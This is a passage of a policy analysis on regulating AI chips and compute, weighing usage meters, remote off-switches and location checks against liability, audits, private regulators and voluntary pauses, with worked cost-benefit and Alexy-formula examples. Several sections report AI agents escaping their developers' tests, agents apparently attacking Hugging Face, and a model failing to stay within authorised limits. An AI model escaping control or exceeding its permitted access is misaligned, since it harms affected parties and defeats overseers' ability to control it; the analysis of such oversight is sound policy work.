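Most of these rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, so they partly depend on the measurements a usage meter would provide. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes regulating whole companies instead of individual models. He points out that "reasoning" models fell below thresholds that lawmakers designed before such models existed, and that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms.

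### Developer rules now in force

Europe has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

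The Commission's first major case concerned the escaped agents. In October, its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details after finding their voluntary explanations insufficient, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. Some say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under that interpretation, the Commission could act against an unreleased model only after it had escaped. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission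 said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

In the United States, most binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called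 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

Congress may override some of the state laws or add to them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear what the party will do about AI and expect that states may move faster.

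The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is too early to count the accord as a working alternative to hardware-level controls.

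### Mitigating harm through defence and resilience

Defences make an attack less likely to succeed, and resilience limits the damage when one does. For AI-assisted hacking, defence means finding and fixing security holes, often with the same AI tools attackers use. For an engineered virus, it means early detection, clean indoor air and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Spam filters show how much a defence can achieve without restricting the underlying technology. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it.

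Defence works whoever the attacker is, including a hostile state or someone running a downloaded model at home. It hardly restricts anyone's freedom, although taxpayers and companies have to pay for it. But an attacker needs to find only one gap, and some defences take years to build. There may be no adequate defence against a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb.

A hardware control may be more useful alongside defensive work than in place of it, because the delay it creates helps most if defenders use the time. If defenders could finish that work before the control took effect, the control would be hard to justify as necessary.

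### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens but lets developers choose their precautions, so it is an obvious less restrictive alternative to hardware controls. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would try it before hardware limits. Negligence law requires a victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the company pay even if it was careful. Liability can improve security. Under American law, credit card holders owe at most $50 for fraudulent charges, so banks have a good reason to invest in preventing fraud.

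The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Gomes finds a similar gap in liability law generally, which encourages commercial companies to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. In the United States, ordinary injury law probably already covers some harms from AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), the White House accord could affect those cases, because voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

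Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but not if a customer uses the model to commit a crime. He argues that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and that intelligence has even more possible uses than a telephone. Lawsuits also tend to target the richest company rather than the guiltiest, and only about half the money awarded reaches victims. But the comparison with telephones is imperfect, because a phone company can't listen to every call and refuse the fraudulent ones, whereas a developer that runs its own model can filter requests and look for suspicious patterns.

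A more basic problem arises when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company five times what it saved. Even careful courts and high damages can't correct this, because the company can't pay more than it has.

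Compulsory insurance would help somewhat. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect the companies it covers and charge them more for taking risks. But insurers limit what they will pay and withdraw when they can't estimate the risk. Ball recounts how makers of vaccines and aeroplanes struggled to get cover in the 1980s because the liability system had become unpredictable. In the American nuclear industry, plant operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost far more, and the plant's owner survived only with government support.

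The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so companies would pay for the risk while they still had the money. This would work only if small accidents usually came before catastrophes and judges could estimate how much worse those accidents might have been.

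Criminal law can deter individuals who have no money to lose. In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced an AI task force that will coordinate prosecutions, including those for misuse by foreign states and criminal organisations, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But prosecutors can rarely bring a foreign intelligence officer to trial, and the threat of prison will not deter someone who expects to die in an attack.

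### Private regulators

Ball's own proposal would give developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for outside supervision. It would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each regulator writes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer may choose a regulator, which certifies the developer and audits it every year.
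4. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer over harm caused by its customers' misuse, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the regulators and can revoke a licence. All the developers certified by that regulator then lose their protection.

Ball expects private regulators to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would, and competition between them to keep costs down. The last rule is meant to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, since one client's disaster could expose that regulator's other clients to lawsuits. But the commission might hesitate to carry out this threat, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and revoking one regulator's licence could remove the protection from much of the industry.

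The scheme's incentive is also weakest for the largest harms. Developers join to avoid paying damages, but a company without enough assets to cover a catastrophe would never pay most of the damages anyway. Ball suggests possibly limiting the protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of damage. Victims could then still sue over larger harms, but the company would have no more money to pay them.

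Private regulation burdens chip owners less than a built-in control would. Ball argues that hardware that inspected computations for misuse would be a government-mandated security vulnerability and could also be used for surveillance. His scheme avoids both problems, but it is voluntary, so a reckless developer can stay out.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Governments would have less need for any of these measures if developers reliably stopped when their models became dangerous. There is some evidence from 2026 that they might not. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

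After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause in training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

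These pauses show that a developer can stop work quickly, at considerable cost to itself and without a court order. A regulator would probably have taken longer. The pauses also suggest that the companies still controlled their own machines. A remote off-switch would have added little, because OpenAI could stop the training itself. A usage meter would have recorded the runs as ordinary work. The incidents therefore support binding safety duties for developers more strongly than they support controls in chips.

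But the pauses are weak evidence that governments can rely on developers to restrain themselves. The main ones came after something had gone wrong, and the companies decided what to stop and when to resume. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. The public also doesn't hear about pauses that companies considered and rejected, so nobody can calculate how often developers stop when they should.

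A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals, the concern behind Anthropic's change of policy. If all the leading developers paused together, none would fall behind, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. A law could solve this problem by requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions, though it would not bind developers in other countries.

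### Hostile states and harms too large to compensate

A hostile state can ignore foreign auditors and is unlikely to pay damages. Only measures that don't need its cooperation still work against it, such as defending likely targets or keeping models and materials out of its reach. In Gomes's comparison of threats from open-weight models, sanctions evasion is the only threat that software safeguards can't address, which leaves hardware controls, export enforcement and penalties for suppliers. Hardware controls therefore have the fewest effective alternatives when the aim is to slow a rival state, though they would probably slow it only modestly.

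Liability is not enough when a harm would be too large to compensate, as Heim and colleagues argue in their case for compute controls. But this doesn't make hardware controls necessary, because evaluations, limits on access and DNA screening also act before the harm occurs. A government that justifies hardware controls by the size of the harm should also have to show that these other preventive measures would fall short.

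| Alternative | Careless developers | Criminals and other individuals | Hostile states | Harms too large to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to models | Little effect on accidents in testing | Useful unless they can get open weights | Only if the state cannot steal or build a similar model | Can prevent some |
| DNA and chemical screening | No effect on most accidents | Strong where the attack needs bought materials | Weak, since a state has its own laboratories | Can prevent some biological and chemical attacks |
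| Evaluations, audits and incident reports | Strong if the law requires them | Indirect, through safer models | No reach over the state's own developers | Can prevent some if officials can block a release |
| Defence and resilience | Limits the damage | Works against any attacker | Works, though a state may overcome it | Can reduce the harm, but may take years |
| Liability and insurance | Strong up to the company's assets and cover | Weak against people without money | Almost none | Inadequate, since nobody can pay in full |
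| Criminal prosecution | Only for serious wrongdoing | Deters some | Rarely reaches those responsible | Comes too late |
| Private regulators | Useful for developers that join | Indirect, through better safeguards | None | Weak incentive to join on account of such harms |
| Voluntary restraint | Depends on the company and its competitors | Indirect, through delayed releases | None | Possible, but nobody can rely on it |

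## Weighing the harm prevented against the burden imposed

Many hardware controls pass a strict necessity test, so the decision often depends on the fourth question, which compares the harm a control would prevent with the full burden it would impose. The few published cost figures mostly cover staff, servers and paperwork, which are probably the smallest part of that burden.

### Privacy and trade secrets

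A record of someone's computing can reveal a lot about them, because people now do much of their work, politics and leisure on computers. But most of the monitoring that Sastry and colleagues discuss applies to companies that develop models, and a simple operation count from a data-centre chip would reveal little about any individual.

Trade secrets are at greater risk. Developers of leading models increasingly keep their training compute secret, because a competitor who knew the figure could estimate the cost of matching the model. Sastry and colleagues note that only a select group within the company knows some of the details a regulator might want. If a regulator collected such details from every developer, a thief could steal them all from one place.

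A control that examines the work itself is more intrusive. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI, a trade association for technology companies, objects that one version of the bill mentions "workload verification methods", which could make foreign customers fear that American officials would learn what they run. ITI calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, so its objection is about trust more than actual spying.

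Engineers hope to let a chip prove one fact about its work without revealing anything else. Ansari thinks this can only partly succeed, because perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed how to prevent "unnecessarily-broad surveillance" through secure chips as an unanswered research question.

### A switch that an attacker could use

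Nvidia calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". In a 2010 paper cited by Sastry and colleagues, the independent researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria raised the same concern about household electricity meters that a utility can switch off remotely.

Nvidia also points to the Clipper chip, an American security device with a back door for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. This suggests that customers avoid a product with a known back door when they can buy another. The chip's failure is weaker evidence about usage meters, which don't give anyone access to the owner's data.

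*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues for building an off-switch into AI chips, which would be especially valuable if the dangers changed quickly, for example if a developer found that a common training method produced power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. Spreading the switch across many small security blocks would make it harder for an owner to keep a forbidden chip running, but it would not stop an intruder who stole the licensing keys from turning off other people's chips.

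Baker and colleagues give another reason for caution. Most designers of high-performance chips, including AI chips, appear to skip important security practices, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack the design. A switch in such a chip could therefore have flaws that nobody has looked for.

A location check could also be used to disable a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists restricting a chip's approximate location among the possible uses of the FlexHEG design. If a chip stopped whenever it couldn't confirm its position, whoever ran the landmark servers could shut it down by not replying, and an attacker could do the same by blocking the network.

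### Cost and performance

The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act is low, but it leaves out most of what companies might pay. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost the export control agency $12 million by 2031, for the equivalent of ten extra staff. It also expects new duties on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. This second estimate covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to supply information on request. The office did not count the cost of security mechanisms in chips, because conditions attached to an export licence are not legally a mandate.

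Software-based location checks would probably be cheap. IAPS estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Infobae reports that CSET also found signal-based checks to be the cheapest of the options in the bill, which include inspections and sworn statements. In the same report, Congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing. Publicly, the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, calls the features "complex, costly, and unproven". A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require officials to analyse the costs.

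New hardware would cost more than software. O'Gara and colleagues expect research, testing and extra components to raise the price of each chip, and the mechanism would also have to meet strict cooling requirements and, where possible, work in data centres cut off from the internet for security. The security researcher Rohlf (2024) points out that circuits added to the main chip take up space that could hold more computing cores. Firmware is cheaper and easier to change, but an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to defeat every copy.

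Even a small loss of speed would be expensive across the whole industry. The real slowdown is unknown, but if a control slowed every AI chip in the world by 1 per cent, owners would lose computing power equal to about 157,000 H100s, which would cost $4.7 billion at $30,000 each.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that the combined expense and disruption of inspecting data centres would be about the same as or less than what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only development that needs very large amounts of compute, but Sastry and colleagues warn that a threshold that looks high today could cover a sizeable part of the industry as companies use more compute.

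### Lost sales and rival supply chains

A hardware control can make a chipmaker lose customers even if it works as promised. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips have any back door or kill switch. The episode shows that suspicion alone can cause a company trouble, although the Chinese government also has a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips.

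A lot of money may be at stake. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026 and has told investors to expect no further revenue there. But no built-in control caused that change, so the figure indicates the size of the market and can't be used as the cost of a location check.

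Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect location checks to increase sales. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026) argues that the checks would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets". This is plausible where the government would otherwise ban the sale. The burden therefore depends on what the government would do without the checks. A buyer in Malaysia gains if the alternative was no chip at all, but loses something if it could have had an unrestricted chip instead of one that has to report its location.

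In the longer term, Sastry and colleagues expect customers who can't get the best chips to use larger numbers of weaker ones and, eventually, to try to build a supply chain without American involvement. A regulator should count this as both an added burden, because American companies would lose sales, and a reduced benefit, because the control would prevent less harm.

### Concentration of power

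Control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, although chip manufacturing is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues warn that giving central authorities more power over compute could help large companies turn regulation against smaller rivals, or help a government suppress dissent. A record of who owns every chip would help honest inspectors, but an official could also use it to punish opponents.

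Countries that import chips can also object that a remote switch would put part of their infrastructure under foreign control. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its member states and can't turn off their nuclear facilities. Sharing the keys among governments would help only partly. If every government in a group had to approve a licence, no single government could allow a forbidden training run, but any of them could stop another country's chips by refusing approval.

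The burden from possible abuse of hardware controls is very hard to estimate, because the abuse might never happen and could last for decades if it did. The same is true of the AI catastrophes that the controls are supposed to prevent. A regulator who counts an unlikely catastrophe in favour of a control should also count unlikely abuses against it.

### The Misuse-Use ratio

Anderljung and Hazell, who developed the Misuse Chain, also propose a way to compare the harm a measure prevents with the lawful use it disrupts. Nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders some good uses, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They assess it by multiplying two ratios:

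- **Value Ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness Ratio** = (share of misuses that the measure catches ÷ share of uses that it catches by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

Multiplying a count by an average gives a total, so the Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse, *H*, divided by the total value of use, *U*.

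For the Targetedness Ratio, take each "effect" as the fraction of harm or value that the measure removes. If a measure catches 60 per cent of misuses and removes half the harm from each, total harm falls by 30 per cent. Call this percentage fall in harm *h*, and the corresponding fall in use value *u*. The Targetedness Ratio is then *h* ÷ *u*, and the product of the two ratios is:

(*H* ÷ *U*) × (*h* ÷ *u*) = *hH* ÷ *uU* = harm averted ÷ use value lost

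This can be called the Misuse-Use ratio. A score above 1 means the harm a measure prevents is greater than the value it destroys. The derivation assumes that the misuses a measure catches are typical. If a meter caught only small, careless developers, it might find 60 per cent of undeclared runs but remove much less than 60 per cent of the danger.

Anderljung and Hazell also define the Targetedness Ratio in words, as the percentage decrease in use value divided by the percentage decrease in harm. This definition, *u* ÷ *h*, is the inverse of their formula and would rank measures in reverse order. For a measure that reduces harm by 30 per cent and use value by 1 per cent, the formula gives 30 and the verbal definition gives 1/30. They must have meant the formula, because they write elsewhere that a measure with minimal effects on use has a high Targetedness Ratio.

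The paper mentions an OpenAI detector that flagged 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. Suppose an email service blocked every message the detector flagged. Suppose also that one message in 100 is AI-written fraud, the rest are honest messages written by people, and each fraud does as much harm as an honest message does good. The Misuse-Use ratio is then (1 ÷ 99) × (26 ÷ 9), or about 0.03, so the blocking would do about 34 times as much harm as it prevented. Most AI computing is also lawful, so a restriction on chips needs to be very well targeted or prevent very large harm.

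### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an undeclared training run leads to a disaster costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Lawful use of the chips is worth $200 billion a year. The government can require a usage meter, a remote off-switch or an alternative package of audits, billing records and power sensors. The "use value lost" includes every burden officials could price.

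| Measure | Harm averted | Use value lost | Misuse-Use ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative package | 25% = $2.5bn | 0.2% = $0.4bn | 6.25 | $2.1bn |
| Usage meter | 30% = $3bn | 1% = $2bn | 1.5 | $1bn |
| Off-switch | 40% = $4bn | 3% = $6bn | 0.67 | –$2bn |

The off-switch prevents the most harm but costs more than it saves, so it would fail even if the government had no other option.

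The meter is easier to justify. It passes a strict necessity test because the alternative package prevents less harm and so isn't equally effective. It also seems to pass the balancing stage, since it averts $3 billion of harm for $2 billion. But choosing the meter over the alternative package would avert only another $0.5 billion of harm and cost the public another $1.6 billion, which is more than $3 for each extra dollar of harm prevented.

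The meter's extra benefit over the alternative therefore does not justify its extra burden. A regulator would miss this if it dropped the alternative for failing to rule out the meter at the necessity stage, then compared the meter with having no policy. The balancing stage should compare each measure with the best available alternative. Under the looser Canadian reading of necessity, the meter might not reach the balancing stage, because the alternative provides five-sixths of its benefit.

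The government could also use both the meter and the alternative package. If they fail for unrelated reasons, together they would avert 47.5 per cent of the harm (1 – 0.75 × 0.70). The meter would then add $2.25 billion of benefit, just enough to justify its $2 billion cost. If the meter caught everything the package caught and only five percentage points more, it would add $0.5 billion of benefit for the same cost. A trial should therefore test both on the same planted training runs, to show how many the meter finds that the package misses.

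If the chance of disaster is ten times lower, at 0.01 per cent a year, but the technology and its burdens stay the same, the expected harm falls to $1 billion and every ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The meter then scores 0.15, the off-switch 0.07 and the alternative package 0.63, so the government should adopt none of them.

### Alexy's Weight Formula

Judges seldom have dollar figures for both sides of a dispute. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy developed a formula for such cases, which he explained in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003). With the letters slightly changed for clarity, it is:

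weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right that a measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the aim it serves.

- ***I* is intensity.** For the right, this is how severely the measure interferes with it. For the aim, it is how much the aim would suffer without the measure. A light effect counts as 1, a moderate effect as 2 and a serious effect as 4.
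- ***A* is abstract weight**, or how important the right or aim is in general. It uses the same scale, and the two values cancel out if they are equal.
- ***R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions.** Reliable assumptions count as 1, plausible ones as ½, and those that are merely not evidently false as ¼.

If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. If it is exactly 1, the legislature may decide.

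Suppose a usage meter would certainly interfere with a company's freedom to do business, but only lightly, while going without it would plausibly do serious damage to public safety. If the right and the aim have equal abstract weight, the result is (1 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 0.5, so the meter is justified. An off-switch that interferes seriously, with the other values unchanged, scores (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2 and fails.

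A good alternative changes the result for the meter. If audits and sensors would already provide most of the protection, public safety would suffer only lightly without the meter. The calculation becomes (1 × 1) ÷ (1 × ½) = 2, and the meter fails, as it did in the dollar example.

Alexy's scale is much coarser than a calculation in dollars. A judge might call both a 0.1 per cent and a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster "plausible", although that difference decided whether any measure was worthwhile in the invented example. Losses of $10 billion and $10 trillion might both be "serious". Alexy also describes a nine-step scale with values up to 256, but someone still has to choose the grade. The formula helps by making judges state their grades openly, so others can see exactly which grade they disagree with.

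### Objections to balancing

Critics of balancing argue that some values can't be measured on the same scale. In a 1988 case about trade between states, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". For example, nobody knows how much of a hospital's privacy is worth giving up for a slightly lower chance of a pandemic.

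Governments can't avoid such choices, though, because refusing to compare the two values still protects one and leaves the other unprotected. Alexy argues that judges can compare them without a common unit, as long as they share a point of view, such as a constitution, from which they can call one effect light and another serious. This is convincing in clear cases but much less so in close ones. If a judge called the meter's interference moderate instead of light, the first result would rise from 0.5 to 1, and nobody could prove which grade was right.

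A regulator can partly avoid the difficulty by first comparing the options without the unpriced burdens. In the invented example, the alternative package is $1.1 billion a year better than the meter before counting any loss of privacy. Officials then need to decide only whether the audits are so much more intrusive than the meter that the extra intrusion outweighs $1.1 billion a year.

The probabilities are also largely guesswork, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. An analyst can instead calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for each measure to be worthwhile. The figures below use the invented example and assume that the government adopts only one measure.

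| Choice | Yearly chance of disaster at which it becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Alternative package instead of nothing | 0.016% (1 in 6,250) |
| Meter instead of the alternative package | 0.32% (about 1 in 310) |
| Off-switch instead of the meter | 0.4% (1 in 250) |

Officials then only have to decide which range the probability falls in. The alternative package is the best choice between 0.016 and 0.32 per cent. The off-switch is the worst of the three options at 0.1 per cent but the best above 0.4 per cent, and informed people can easily differ by a factor of four about such an unlikely event. They can use the calculation to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle it.

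Another weakness of expected values is that an advocate could justify almost any control by describing a bigger disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000 trillion also comes to an expected loss of $10 billion. Alexy's reliability term limits this by requiring better evidence for a serious interference than for a light one. However, the evidence for some dangers may not arrive until the disaster happens.

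Another objection is that some rights should not be weighed at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over ordinary arguments about the general welfare, and Jürgen Habermas warned that they lose their protective force when courts treat them as values to be balanced. The Misuse-Use ratio is particularly vulnerable to this criticism because it does not reflect who bears the burden. The ratio is the same whether every user loses 1 per cent of their use value or one user in 100 loses all of it, even if the users who lose everything are the government's critics.

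Most of what chip owners stand to lose, such as speed, money and sales, has no absolute protection, and governments routinely trade such interests off against safety. Where a more basic right is at stake, a legislature can set a fixed limit first and weigh benefits against burdens only within it. The EU Charter does this by protecting the essence of each right, whatever the benefit of violating it. For AI chips, a fixed limit might be a ban on any function that reads the content of a customer's work.

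The Chip Security Act sets no such limit on off-switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only doesn't require them. Alexy's formula doesn't set a fixed limit either. If the evidence for the danger became fully reliable, the off-switch's score would fall from 2 to 1, and the legislature would be free to require off-switches. People who believe that no government should be able to turn off its citizens' computers would still object.

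## Whether hardware controls should be a fallback or a default

In the invented example, a remote off-switch was the worst of three measures when a disaster was unlikely and the best when it was more than four times likelier. A government that can't tell which case it faces may want to make the switch a fallback rather than a default. A default applies from the start, while a government uses a fallback only after other measures have proved insufficient or someone has shown that they would be. The choice is harder for chips than for most regulation, because a legislature can raise a fine in weeks but can't add a circuit to chips that companies have already bought.

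### The argument for waiting

The case for a fallback combines points from several works:

1. Measures that act close to the harm are usually better targeted than measures that act far from it.
2. Chip controls burden many people who do nothing harmful.
3. Power over chips is easy to abuse and hard to remove.
4. Governments should therefore not control chips until other measures are insufficient.

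The first premise comes from Anderljung and Hazell, who argue that people who act later know more about what happened. A chipmaker knows even less than a model's developer. Anderljung and Hazell add that the police mostly punish crimes after the fact. But they also list exceptions, such as commercial drones with built-in geofences, which make the drone hover when it reaches a forbidden area. A geofence works well as a default because it depends only on the drone's position, whereas a control on an AI chip would have to depend on the purpose of a computation, which the chip can't determine.

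This premise has less force against chip functions that only produce evidence. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures such as watermarks in AI-generated images, because these hardly affect lawful use and make it easier for platforms and the police to act later. A chip's signed location report similarly makes it easier for export investigators to act.

The second premise is true even of narrow proposals. A rule that exempts laptops and gaming cards leaves most computer owners unaffected, but most work in the data centres it covers is also lawful.

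Sastry and colleagues cite critics of central control, among them Adam Thierer, and warn that concentrated power has sometimes led to catastrophe. Vitalik Buterin similarly thinks the central authority is often itself the source of risk. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technology and defence, he recalls that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Requirements can also grow. The Chip Security Act of 2025 was mainly about location checks, but it also called for officials to study other mechanisms and "determine if any new mechanisms should be required", according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*.

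Power over chips may not be hard to remove. The American reporting rule for large training runs lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025. A circuit stays in a chip for as long as the chip is in use, but new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and a government stopped requiring an off-switch, chips with the switch would supply at most half of the total after one year and a tenth after three years and four months. The power would fade unless the government kept renewing the requirement, so a legislature could limit that power by making the requirement expire.

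### What "insufficient" means

Whether hardware controls should be a fallback or a default depends on whether other measures have to fail first. Sastry and colleagues, like Heim and colleagues, would reserve compute controls for risks that penalties after the fact can't deal with. This limits which risks justify a control, but it doesn't require a government to wait until other measures have failed.

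Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions for restricting capabilities:

- **Measures at later stages are not effective enough**, as with nuclear weapons.
- **The harm is large**, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of real people, had so little legitimate value that a ban would cost almost nothing. AI chips are the opposite case, so a control on them has to rely on the absolute size of the harm.
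- **A targeted measure exists**, meaning one that has little effect on lawful use.

The paper's summary joins the three conditions with "and", but the body treats each as a factor that makes a restriction more likely to be warranted. If all three are required, a control that stops a lot of lawful computing fails however great the danger, whereas if they are factors, a large enough harm can make up for poor targeting.

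Neither reading requires a disaster to happen first. Officials can show in advance that a company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. Waiting for other measures to fail is sensible for chip smuggling, because a government can learn from the first thousand smuggled chips and tighten its rules, but it makes no sense for a harm that a society would not recover from. A reasonable fallback rule for such harms would require evidence that other measures would fail, and would leave open how early a government may prepare.

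### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin would start with liability. He would place it mainly on users, because they decide what an AI system does, and also on deployers and developers, who have more money. He also suggests holding the owners of any equipment liable if an AI hacks it during a catastrophic attack, which would give them a reason to secure it.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. It would work like this:

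1. Manufacturers add a trusted chip to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The trusted chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, the hardware stops.

The signatures are the same for every device, so nobody can authorise one machine without authorising all the others. Buterin would also consider requiring proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

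Buterin insists on this all-or-nothing design because he thinks militaries are the likeliest to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules. A law that orders a shutdown can contain exceptions, but a shared signature makes them very difficult. The design also treats countries equally. He contrasts it with a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. He also expects people to resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their own computers, because connecting every week is a nuisance.

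Buterin admits the pause would be temporary. He expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. In the meantime, people would have to build defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

The design protects individuals well, since no government could use it to switch off a critic's computers. But that protection also makes the soft pause completely untargeted. It would stop a hospital's image analysis along with a dangerous training run, so it clearly fails Anderljung and Hazell's third condition, and only a very large harm could justify using it.

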